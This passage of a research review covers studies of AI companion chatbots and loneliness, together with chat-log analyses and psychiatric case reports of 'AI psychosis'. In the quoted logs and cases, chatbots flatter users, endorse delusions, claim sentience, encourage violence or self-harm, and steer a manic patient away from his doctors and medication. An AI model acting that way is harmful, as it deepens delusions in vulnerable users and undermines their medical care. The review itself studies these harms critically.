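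| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 adults | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Relationship-seeking, topic and memory | Not directly | More attachment, no effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 155 adults | 3 weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Replika or word games | No | No difference in loneliness or social health |
| Li, 296 students | 2 weeks, 8 to 10 messages a day | Chatbot, fellow student or diary | No | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
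| Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, 981 adults | 4 weeks, about 5 minutes a day | Text or voice, and topic | No | Heavier users lonelier, personal topics raised preference for AI |
| Cachia and colleagues, 486 students | 6 weeks, about 3.5 days a week | App or waiting list | No | Small gains in belonging and loneliness, none in depression or anxiety |

Participants in these trials spent little time with the chatbots. Those in the ChatGPT trial talked for about two and a half hours in total, and the Replika users for at least three and a half if they kept to the schedule. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening passes both totals within a week.

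### People who choose a companion and people who are given one

Most people in these trials hadn't asked for a chatbot. Two further experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that this matters. The researchers asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute conversation. Both the AI and the human partners had instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people who shared an experience.

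People who chose to talk to an AI and got one rated the conversation as more empathetic and satisfying than people who talked to a human did. People who wanted a human but got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but their other ratings were generally no better. The AI's replies were equally empathetic in both cases, as rated by a language model, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. These experiments were separate from the 28-day trial, in which nobody chose whether to have a chatbot.

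A trial that gives every participant an AI companion may therefore underestimate how much comfort companions give to people who seek them out. It may also underestimate the risks. Five minutes with the AI made even people who had wanted a human more likely to choose AI the next time, and people who already want an AI companion can repeat the experience as often as they like.

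## Surveys and interviews with people who use AI companions

Surveys and interviews reach people who chose a companion and kept using it, often for months. They can show who these people are, how they are doing and what they think of the relationship. But researchers don't control which chatbot people use or why, so it is much harder to tell what causes what.

### Well-being among Character.AI users

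On Character.AI, people chat with characters that other users have created, or create their own. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, surveyed 1,131 of its US users, all of whom had used it for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat logs. (The 2025 preprint, *The Rise of AI Companions*, gave this number as 244. It has no connection with Rainie and Husser's report of the same name.)

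Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. The average was their well-being score. The researchers used three methods to identify people who used chatbots for companionship. With each method, companionship use was associated with lower well-being among people who used chatbots equally intensively.

| Sign of companionship use | How common it was | Difference in well-being |
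|---|---|---|
| Companionship is the user's main reason for using chatbots | 11.8% of users | −0.48 points |
| The user describes the relationship in terms such as "friend" or "partner" | 51.1% of users | −0.32 points |
| More of the user's donated conversations are about companionship | Varied between users | −0.27 points per standard deviation |

Half of the well-being statements are about relationships with other people. Someone who turns to a chatbot because he has nobody to talk to will therefore score low before the chatbot has had any effect on him. In a model that takes account of how many close friends and relatives people have, the first gap is only 0.22 points. (That model leaves out how intensively people used chatbots, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

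Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being, but this held only for those who came mainly for something other than company, such as entertainment. Going by Zhang and colleagues' figures, intensity had almost no relationship with well-being among people who came mainly for company. The intensity scale also includes a question about whether people are proud to tell others they use chatbots, so a heavy user who is ashamed of it gets a lower score than one who isn't.

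The contrast was sharper for self-disclosure to the chatbot. Among people who came mainly for company, an increase of one standard deviation in self-disclosure went with a drop of about 0.3 points in well-being, while among everyone else it went with a very slight rise. The drop may not mean that confiding in a chatbot does harm, although confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. The questions asked whether people felt less shy, nervous or embarrassed when talking to a chatbot, so they measured how safe people felt, and a person who finds other people frightening would score high. The donated chats also suggest that troubled users had more to confide. Of the conversations with high self-disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts.

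The results for intensity and self-disclosure depend on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main reason for use. Neither result was significant when the researchers instead used people's own descriptions of the relationship.

### Does it matter how many friends a user has?

According to the preprint's summary, using chatbots for companionship was associated with lower well-being, particularly among people who lacked strong human support. The revised paper drops the claim that the association was stronger in this group. People with fewer close ties were more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the association with lower well-being was about the same regardless of how many close ties they had. A further test indicated that any difference was too small to matter.

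Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), doesn't reflect this change. It reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small social networks. In the paper's regression, however, more intense use went with higher well-being. For each standard deviation of intensity, well-being was about 0.36 points higher among people with small networks (one standard deviation below average) and 0.14 points higher among people with large ones.

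Zhang and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that having many friends makes less difference to heavy users, which they think fits the idea that chatbots weaken the benefits of friendship. The result also fits the more hopeful idea that people with few friends gain most from a chatbot. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right, or whether either is.

### Seven kinds of user

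Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Their statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, but chatbot use accounted for little of that. The strongest predictors were neuroticism, a tendency toward frequent worry and low moods (0.36), and social network size (−0.32). Disagreeable people were also lonelier. Typical session length did not significantly predict loneliness once the model included these other factors.

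Problematic use did predict loneliness (0.17). Its signs include losing control over how much one chats and feeling bad when the chatbot isn't available. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer sessions create more chances for such habits to form, and that these habits then make people lonelier. The estimated effect of longer sessions through problematic use is tiny (0.018), and loneliness might equally lead to problematic use.

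The researchers also sorted users into seven types. The numbers below are standard deviations above or below the average user.

| Type of user | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
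| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the highest levels of problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said that chatting had improved their dealings with other people. The lonely moderate users had nearly as much problematic use, but they had few social contacts and tended to prefer chatbots to people. This contrast suggests that problematic use alone is not enough to make someone lonely.

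The types are convenient labels more than natural groups. The silhouette score, a standard check on such groupings that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.04, which means that the average participant was about as close to another group as to their own. Liu and colleagues also chose the traits for sorting people partly because they were related to loneliness, so the groups were bound to differ in loneliness. The comparison shows that heavy users can be content, but it can't show that a lonely person would become a fulfilled one by using a chatbot differently.

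### What users say about their companions

Users tend to speak well of their companions. In early 2023, Guingrich and Graziano asked 82 regular Replika users how the relationship had affected their social lives (*Chatbots as Social Companions*, 2023). On a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 very helpful, the average ratings were 5.2 for social interactions, 4.8 for relationships with family and friends, and 5.6 for self-esteem. A comparison group of 135 people who didn't use companions expected that having one would be neutral or slightly harmful.

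Some of these users described getting more than flattery from their companions. One valued "a companion who always accepts me, but who also has corrected me", which is close to what Rogers meant by acceptance. Another thought that caring for a Replika had probably prevented two suicides. That fits Li's suggestion, from the trial with student texting partners, that people benefit from looking after someone else.

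Character.AI users gave more mixed answers when Zhang and colleagues asked about both good and bad effects. Some said they had practised social skills or managed panic attacks. Others said they had stopped making friends, and one said she no longer talked to her husband. Another said the chatbot had changed their expectations of friends, because chatbots respect boundaries while "real people cross boundaries and disrespect you". Turkle predicted such complaints, and they are consistent with the small drop in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial.

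Not all of these users wanted agreement. One wrote, "Mainly I seek alternative viewpoints by asking counters to my opinions or methods." In the donated conversations, one chatbot plays a child who defies the user, and another dismisses the user's views on heavy metal. People can evidently enjoy a companion that opposes them, at least when they have set up the conflict themselves.

### Attachment without belief

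*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared people who used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week, surveying 204 and interviewing 30. People mostly treated Replika as a friend and ChatGPT as an assistant, but the roles overlapped. About a third of the ChatGPT interviewees had also used it for emotional support, often after a move or some other upheaval, and about half of the Replika interviewees used it for practical tasks such as help with writing.

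Replika users rated their love for the chatbot at 6.6 out of 10 on average, but its personhood at 3.5 out of 7. ChatGPT users gave average ratings of 2.4 for love and 2.3 for personhood. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for feeling deeply attached to a chatbot without accepting that it is really a person. Interviewees said that a conversation feels real in the moment, but that they remember they are talking to a chatbot when they stop to think about it. One ChatGPT user doubted that the program was alive but felt that deleting it would be like "killing it".

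Many users did not deny that their companion was a person. About half of the Replika interviewees thought their companion had genuine humanlike qualities, and 27% of the Replika users surveyed believed that some AI is already sentient, compared with 9% of the ChatGPT users. The averages don't show whether the people who felt the most love were the ones who denied personhood.

### Do users see through the mirror?

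A user can know that a chatbot isn't a person without noticing that it is giving his own views back to him. Projection concerns whether he recognizes those views as his own. The man whose sister didn't answer his text may know that he is typing to a program and still think it has independently concluded that she despises him.

One of Manoli's interviewees, a divorced man of 43, called his Replika a "blank slate" that could fully match him, without the baggage that people bring. He had stopped looking for human dates because it gave him all he needed "without the hassle that the human partner can bring". Yet he also praised AI companions for being honest. A blank slate that matches its user has no view of its own to be honest about, so he may have known that it generally mirrored him but still trusted particular things it told him. On Rosa's account he might be alienated, however content he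 is. But he had already decided that romance was no longer realistic for him, so the companion may not have replaced a human relationship he would otherwise have had.

Two other Replika users in the study used it as a diary for self-reflection. This is the clearest example in the interviews of people knowingly using a companion to examine their own thoughts, and it resembles the cognitive mirror that some theorists hope for. The interviews don't show whether these two learned more about themselves than they would have by writing in a notebook.

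Users can also remove responses that don't mirror them. A 50-year-old woman who had grown attached to her Replika asked whether it should recommend that she delete it if it loved her unconditionally. The chatbot replied that it wanted a week or two of holiday. Heartbroken, she begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory. In Winnicott's terms, she had met something that seemed outside her control, and she responded by taking control. Jessica Benjamin would doubt that love controlled in this way could satisfy anyone. The chatbot was probably only continuing a scene about a couple in trouble, so even its apparent independence may have come from her question.

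Companies can also change a companion, and users can't undo the change. In 2023, Replika's owner removed erotic content after Italy imposed sanctions, and some chatbots began to call their users' suggestions gross. Guingrich and Graziano report that many users felt their companion's personality had changed, and that some felt as if they had gone through a real breakup. Presumably most of them knew that a company ran the app, but they were still hurt.

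Knowing that a companion is artificial can also take away comfort. A Character.AI user described an earlier attachment to chatbots as almost delusional. Now, when they feel low and want to chat, they said, "I remember that the bot is entirely fictitious", and their loneliness gets worse. In the experiments, an AI label had a milder effect of the same kind, making people feel less heard. A Replika user in Guingrich and Graziano's survey felt sad because their companion reminded them of the human contact they were missing.

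Guingrich and Graziano found that the more humanlike users thought Replika was, the more they reported that it had helped their social lives (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation was almost the same, 0.50, among people who had never used a companion and were only imagining the benefits. Conversations with a companion can't explain the correlation in that group, so they may not explain it among users either. The finding therefore may not show that companions work best for people who forget they are talking to a machine.

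These accounts show fairly clearly that knowing a companion is a program doesn't prevent attachment, though remembering it at the wrong moment can hurt. They contain much less evidence about beliefs. None of these studies tested whether users who recognised that a reply was an echo were less likely to trust it than users who didn't. The nearest evidence is from Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where AI labels didn't weaken a reply's influence, but people learned from those labels only who had written the reply, not that it flattered them.

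### Who answers, and what nobody asked

These studies recruited people who had kept using a companion. Guingrich and Graziano found their users on a Reddit forum for Replika, and Manoli and colleagues recruited partly from similar fan communities. Someone who tried a companion, disliked it and deleted it wouldn't be there to answer. The Replika trial suggests that most people stop using one, so samples like these probably make companions look more helpful than they are to the average person who tries one.

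The samples can also make companions look more harmful, since lonely and depressed people have more reason to seek them out. The Replika users in Manoli and colleagues' survey were more depressed than the ChatGPT users and had less education and lower incomes, but any of these differences could have existed before they started using Replika.

Following the same people over time gives better evidence about change than a single survey. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combines interview-style accounts from users with quasi-experiments on Reddit posts, which look for effects without randomly assigning anyone to a companion. Aalto University reported the mixed results under the title *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026). However, a bereavement could lead someone both to download a companion and to write sadder posts. People who have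 grown used to confiding in a chatbot may also describe their loneliness more openly without being any lonelier.

The largest gap in these surveys is that they barely measured mirroring. Zhang and colleagues asked how much people used chatbots and how freely they confided in them, but not whether the chatbots agreed with them. Their data can count someone as a companionship user whether his character insults or adores him. Liu and colleagues did ask how similar people thought their chatbot was to them, but their final model of loneliness doesn't include similarity as a predictor. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users felt more similar to their chatbot than ChatGPT users did (4.9 versus 3.5 out of 7), but their questions were about how connected people felt, and people could feel connected without any mirroring.

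Users could also see a companion as similar to themselves because they have changed. Guingrich and Graziano cite work by Wilkenfeld and colleagues, who found that Replika users came to communicate more like their chatbot over time. After months of this, a user might see a close resemblance and conclude that the companion had learned to be like him.

Researchers who already collect chat logs could test whether users recognise their own ideas when a chatbot repeats them. They could show users passages from their conversations, ask who first suggested each idea, and check the answers against the log. A user who credits the chatbot with an opinion he typed two days earlier has mistaken his own view for an independent one. The researchers could then see whether people who often make this mistake hold those opinions more confidently than people who rarely make it.

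## Conversation logs and clinical cases

A chat log shows who raised an idea first and how the other side answered, details that people often misremember. Clinical notes add what a patient had taken, how much they had slept and how the illness developed. But neither can show what would have happened without the chatbot, so they can't establish that it caused the illness. They are also a poor guide to how common such cases are, because people hand over their logs when something has gone wrong, and psychiatrists write about chatbots only when someone mentions them.

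### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and journalists had already written about some of them. The researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Where they could identify the model, it was GPT-4o in about four fifths of the messages. (Mehta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this one, also fitted their two-way model to messages from 19 people, so the two studies are probably not independent.)

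About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half contained discussions of the chatbot's sentience. One user developed a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and fell in love with it. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

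Moore and colleagues defined 28 kinds of message and had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, identify which of these kinds each message fit. They averaged the results across participants because one person's log contained nearly a third of all the messages. They also labelled a small sample themselves to check the model's labels.

| What the chatbot's message did | Average share of chatbot messages | Labels in the sample that people confirmed |
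|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Claimed a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| Dismissed evidence against the user's story | 2.7% | No labels to check |

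The study classes all of these as sycophancy except endorsing delusions, claiming sentience and claiming a unique connection, but its description of the categories also puts claiming a unique connection under sycophancy. It gives the share of chatbot messages that showed some sign of sycophancy as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another.

Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while the chatbot endorsed delusions in about twice that share of its messages. This fits the idea that chatbots elaborate on false beliefs as well as repeating them. But a long reply has more room for a delusional sentence than a short question does, so counting messages may exaggerate the difference.

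### Checking the labels

The model's labels matched the majority view of three human raters for 77.9% of the 560 messages in the sample. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model applied the label to 53% of the messages and people applied it to 34%. If both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed 49% of the time (0.53 × 0.34 + 0.47 × 0.66). Kappa is therefore (0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. Agreement among the human raters was only slightly higher, at 0.61 on a similar measure.

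The model applied 116 labels that people rejected and missed only 8 that people would have applied. Half of the sample consisted of messages the model had already labelled, which makes over-labelling easier to find. But in the other half, chosen at random, the model applied 49 labels where people applied 25, so many of the study's percentages are probably too high.

The result for claims of sentience is the most trustworthy in the table, because people accepted nearly all of the model's labels. The result for "grand significance" is much less certain, because people rejected most of the model's labels and agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. For restatements, people mostly agreed with one another but rejected two thirds of the model's labels. If that rate held for the whole collection, the chatbot restated users' words in about 12% of its messages instead of 36%,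 though nine labels are too few for a firm estimate.

### Is restating someone's words sycophantic?

The study's instructions for labelling restatements include "empathetic or neutral reflections". If a chatbot told the man whose sister didn't answer his text, "You're saying she didn't answer, and that she has always despised you," the reply would count as a sign of sycophancy, though Rogerian therapists routinely say such things. The instructions for labelling praise similarly include emotional reassurance, even when the reply contains no praise.

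The overall figure of 70% or 80% therefore combines flattery with behaviour that may be harmless or helpful. It measures mirroring and affirmation more than sycophancy, and a good therapist's transcripts might also score high. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that many of their 28 behaviours occur in conversations without delusions, and they don't offer the list as a test for which conversations involve them.

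However, the researchers included restatements because these were often the first step towards flattery. In these logs, the chatbot commonly rephrased a user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that it had enormous implications.

Some restatements also endorse an idea without praising it. In one of the study's examples, a user describes a magnetic energy device, and the chatbot replies that the user has "essentially outlined a system" that stores energy in a plasma arc. This implies that the device would work. "You think you've found a way to store energy" would have restated the idea while marking it as the user's belief. Gergely and Watson's theory of marked mirroring makes the same distinction for feelings, and Rogers's "to you it feels like" makes it for opinions. If researchers labelled marked and unmarked restatements separately, they could test whether delusions grow more after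 the unmarked ones.

### What happened before and after

Because logs preserve the order of messages, Moore and colleagues could examine what followed a particular remark. Within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience, than it was across the whole collection. That baseline includes conversations with no romance in them, so part of the increase reflects the kind of conversation people were having. Comparing messages within the same conversation would better test whether the chatbot was responding to the remark.

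Romantic messages also predicted longer conversations. The researchers fitted

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (behaviour present) + b₂ × (position in the conversation)

and found that after a romantic message, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After the chatbot claimed sentience, it was over 50% longer. Such claims may keep people talking. Equally, people who are already absorbed may talk for longer and invite more of them, and the formula includes nothing about how absorbed a user was.

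The researchers read and confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and 82 in which they expressed thoughts of violence.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

(The study's text also gives 17% for encouraging violence, but that looks like the figure for discouraging it.) These percentages are less certain than the counts of users' messages, because the researchers didn't check every chatbot reply by hand. In the validation sample, human reviewers agreed with only 3 of the 10 replies the model had labelled as facilitating violence, and 3 of 10 for self-harm. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages, so much of the right-hand column may reflect replies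 to those two people.

Even a few such replies would be serious. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. It accepted his grief, his explanation for it and his wish for revenge. Acknowledging only his grief would still have been emotional mirroring, and the chatbot could then have discouraged violence.

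### How these logs compare with ordinary use

Moore and colleagues didn't apply their labels to conversations that had gone well, so their study doesn't show which behaviours are unusual. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues point out that this is about half a million people out of 800 million. Conversations like those of the 19 participants are therefore a very small part of ordinary use. The figure doesn't mean that ChatGPT made half a million people ill, since people who are already psychotic or manic use chatbots too.

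Augustin and colleagues' review also describes research on ordinary conversations with chatbots. Chen and colleagues found that, in 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o, chatbot and user adapted to each other's language. The chatbot adapted strongly to the user's first message, while users moved towards the chatbot's language gradually, for example in their use of pronouns. A separate analysis of 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries found that chatbots adapted more than users did. Style mirroring is therefore common in ordinary conversations, so its presence in a delusional user's log is not evidence that it contributed to the delusion.

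Viewpoint mirroring is more closely linked to false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They reported that beliefs were most often at risk because Claude validated what the user had said. The next most common reason was false precision, meaning specific claims about things nobody could know. Users built on beliefs that Claude had validated and came back for more validation, but rarely asked it to help test those beliefs.

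So the pattern in Moore and colleagues' logs isn't limited to people who report harm. But Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for distortion, and a log can't show whether a user believed the reply after the conversation.

### A manic episode with a transcript

In one published case, psychiatrists had the patient's conversation with a chatbot as well as his medical history. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department in England with his partner and friend. About a week earlier, he had taken a large amount of magic mushrooms along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He also had gambling debts, stress at work and continuing grief for a parent.

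He spoke rapidly and jumped between ideas. He believed his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that it deserved study because it was linked to AI. He had been having long conversations with GPT-4o, which he said were for "post-psychedelic integration" (making sense of the drug experience).

The transcript begins after he took the drugs and continues until he was in the emergency department. He told the chatbot that he had "cracked the code" and asked whether he had created a parallel universe. He also hoped that his recorded thoughts would make him rich and famous. The chatbot's replies included ideas that he had not raised.

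| Subject of the conversation | Chatbot's words | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| Having created a parallel universe | "You've shifted your perception so dramatically that reality feels upgraded" | A figurative version that is easier to accept |
| Being the first person to use AI after taking psilocybin | "That's new human territory" | A claim about other people that the chatbot had no way to check |
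| Insomnia | "You're just glowing from the inside out" | A flattering explanation of a symptom |
| The meaning of mania | "you're here, checking in, wanting care. That's strength" | An argument that he couldn't be manic because he had asked about it |
| Being in hospital | "systems react instead of understand" | A reason to distrust his doctors |
| Whether its answers were correct | "they're correct for your situation" | A guarantee of its own reliability |

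Of these replies, the one about mania has the most harmful reasoning. The chatbot correctly told him that manic people usually lose insight, then treated his question as proof that he still had it. By that argument, any doubt he expressed about his health would be evidence that he was well. He had not made this argument himself, so the chatbot did more than echo him.

The chatbot sometimes disagreed with him. It advised him to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan or release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it affirmed the self-image behind the plans it challenged, so a test that only measured whether each conversation contained some disagreement would miss the problem.

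The chatbot also told him that he was using technology as a mirror, and he repeated this to his doctors. Although he could call the chatbot a mirror, he still treated its replies as confirmation. He later recalled that he had trusted it after years of reliable use at home and at work, and had begun to ignore his family, friends and doctors.

Of the chatbot's possible effects on his behaviour, the clearest is his refusal of medication. Doctors prescribed olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but the chatbot discouraged him from taking it and recommended supplements. He declined the drug and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. But he might have declined it anyway, since he refused it again several weeks later in a private hospital, after he had agreed to restrictions on his chatbot use and recognised that the chatbot had amplified his ideas.

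Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause of the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. Lack of sleep and stress can also bring on such symptoms, and mania may itself lead someone to talk to a chatbot for hours. The man's recovery doesn't show what caused the episode, because several things changed at once. Doctors detained him, treated him with medication and therapy and restored his sleep, while a care plan that read "no ChatGPT" kept him away from the chatbot. He also stopped taking psychedelic drugs.

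After recovering, he gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. He tried this only once, and probably without the long conversation that had preceded the original replies, but the result suggests that a chatbot could have answered him differently from GPT-4o.

### Two other cases

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had never been psychotic, but she had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant and had just gone 36 hours without enough sleep. She also had experience with language models and understood how they work, but this evidently didn't protect her.

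A woman looking for a digital version of her dead brother gave a chatbot details about him and prompted it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were becoming real. When she became convinced that he had left a digital persona for her to find, it told her, "You're not crazy," and hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital.

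Her second episode came three months later, when she was back on the stimulant, had stopped her antipsychotic and was again short of sleep after air travel. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but it now ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The delusion about her brother returned, largely without the chatbot's encouragement, so the chatbot's agreement was probably not necessary for the second episode. It may still have contributed to the first, since people who have had one psychotic episode may relapse more easily, and the chatbot had already helped her develop the belief that returned.

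The third patient was younger and had sent far more messages. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital after a week without sleep, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found that she had sent a chatbot thousands of messages over the previous three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked felt the same way about her, and its answers about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, probably had a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

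"I would stay up at night for 5 hours speaking to it," she said afterwards. All three cases involve sleep loss, which could lead to illness even if the chatbot didn't agree with its users, since long arguments could also keep them awake. Researchers with time-stamped logs could examine whether symptoms follow nights of heavy use more closely than they follow flattering replies, although sleeplessness is itself a symptom of mania.

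### Searching patient records

Published cases tend to be striking, so two teams searched the records of whole psychiatric services. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Sidse Olsen, Christian Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in central Denmark for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. They found 181 relevant notes on 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients, PsyPost reports. The most common possible harm was worsened delusions, in 11 cases. Other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

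Aarhus University's *New research* reports that some patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. Notes mentioning possible harm became more frequent over time, but Østergaard attributes part of this increase to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also thinks far more cases have gone undetected, because the search could find only what clinicians had written down.

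Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, made a similar search at a medical centre in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI without any record of using a chatbot, and 17 had used one harmlessly, for instance to find recipes.

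The 28 patients are 0.013% of everyone who received mental health care at the centre. The 11 Danish patients with worsened delusions are about 0.02% of the patients in the Danish study. These figures don't measure the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the other patients used one. Bergson and colleagues see their estimate as consistent with OpenAI's 0.07%, but OpenAI's figure is a share of users in one week and theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, so how close the two figures are is not evidence about the true rate.

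Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 users whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, clinicians may ask more questions about daily life when someone first becomes psychotic, and so learn about chatbot use more often.

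### Four roles a chatbot might play

A chatbot can be part of a psychotic episode without agreeing with the user. Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous proposed four roles a chatbot can play, and Bergson and colleagues used these roles to classify their 28 patients.

| Role | What it means | Example | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | The chatbot sets off symptoms in someone who was healthy | A man with no psychiatric diagnosis asks ChatGPT about his son's assignment and within three weeks believes he has invented a revolutionary formula | 3 |
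| Amplifier | It worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | A man already manic after taking drugs hears that he is at the frontier of human consciousness | 18 |
| Co-author | It develops a harmful story with the user through repeated exchanges | A chatbot "finds" references to spies and a demonic symbol in a restaurant receipt | 0 |
| Object | It becomes the subject of a delusion | Ms. A believes that ChatGPT is testing her | 6 |

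One patient did not fit any of the roles. The first example comes from a news report cited in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), and the receipt comes from one cited by Augustin and colleagues. Neither report gives as reliable a medical history as a clinical case.

Mirroring matters most when a chatbot amplifies a delusion or helps create one. Someone could form a delusion about a chatbot even if it constantly contradicted him, just as people have formed delusions about radios and satellites. For example, Ms. A's later belief that ChatGPT was "phishing" her didn't require ChatGPT to agree with her.

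The absence of chatbot co-authors in the clinical cases probably reflects how medical records are written more than how chatbots behave. A clinician might write that a patient's chatbot confirmed his suspicions, but is unlikely to record whether the patient or the chatbot invented each detail. Researchers need the conversation itself to identify a co-author, and in Moore and colleagues' logs the chatbots often contributed new details. One produced an entire framework of mystical physics, which the user then developed with it.

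Catalysts and amplifiers are also hard to tell apart. The difference depends on whether the person was already becoming ill, and early signs such as poor sleep or unusual excitement are easy to overlook until something dramatic happens. Logs that begin months before an episode would help researchers check whether a strange belief appeared before or after the chatbot's encouragement, but an illness can begin before a person writes anything odd.

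### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

"AI psychosis" describes delusions that emerge or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues explain that it doesn't match any existing diagnostic category, and that hallucinations and disordered thinking appear in the reports much less often than delusions. They also warn that cause and effect may be reversed, with an undetected illness leading someone to use a chatbot heavily.

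The label covers people with very different conditions. Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients included seven with schizophrenia, seven with bipolar disorder, three with brief psychotic disorder and one with substance-induced psychosis. Another eight had psychosis their doctors hadn't yet been able to specify. Grouping patients by the technology they used does little to predict how their illnesses will develop or which treatment will help.

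Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list four situations that can't be reliably told apart using existing reports. A chatbot may supply the theme of an ordinary psychotic illness, or of delusions that arise from a mood disorder. Stress related to AI may set off psychosis in a vulnerable person. A chatbot may also reinforce an idea that preoccupies someone who isn't psychotic. Only some of these involve a chatbot making someone ill. Tong and colleagues nevertheless call the phenomenon "AI-induced psychosis". They explain that "induced" isn't meant to imply a cause, but most readers will think it does.

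Joseph Pierre, who treated Ms. A, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Moore and colleagues use "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, also treats the popular term "AI psychosis" as a description. It concludes that existing evidence can suggest mechanisms, such as reinforcement through sycophantic replies, but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

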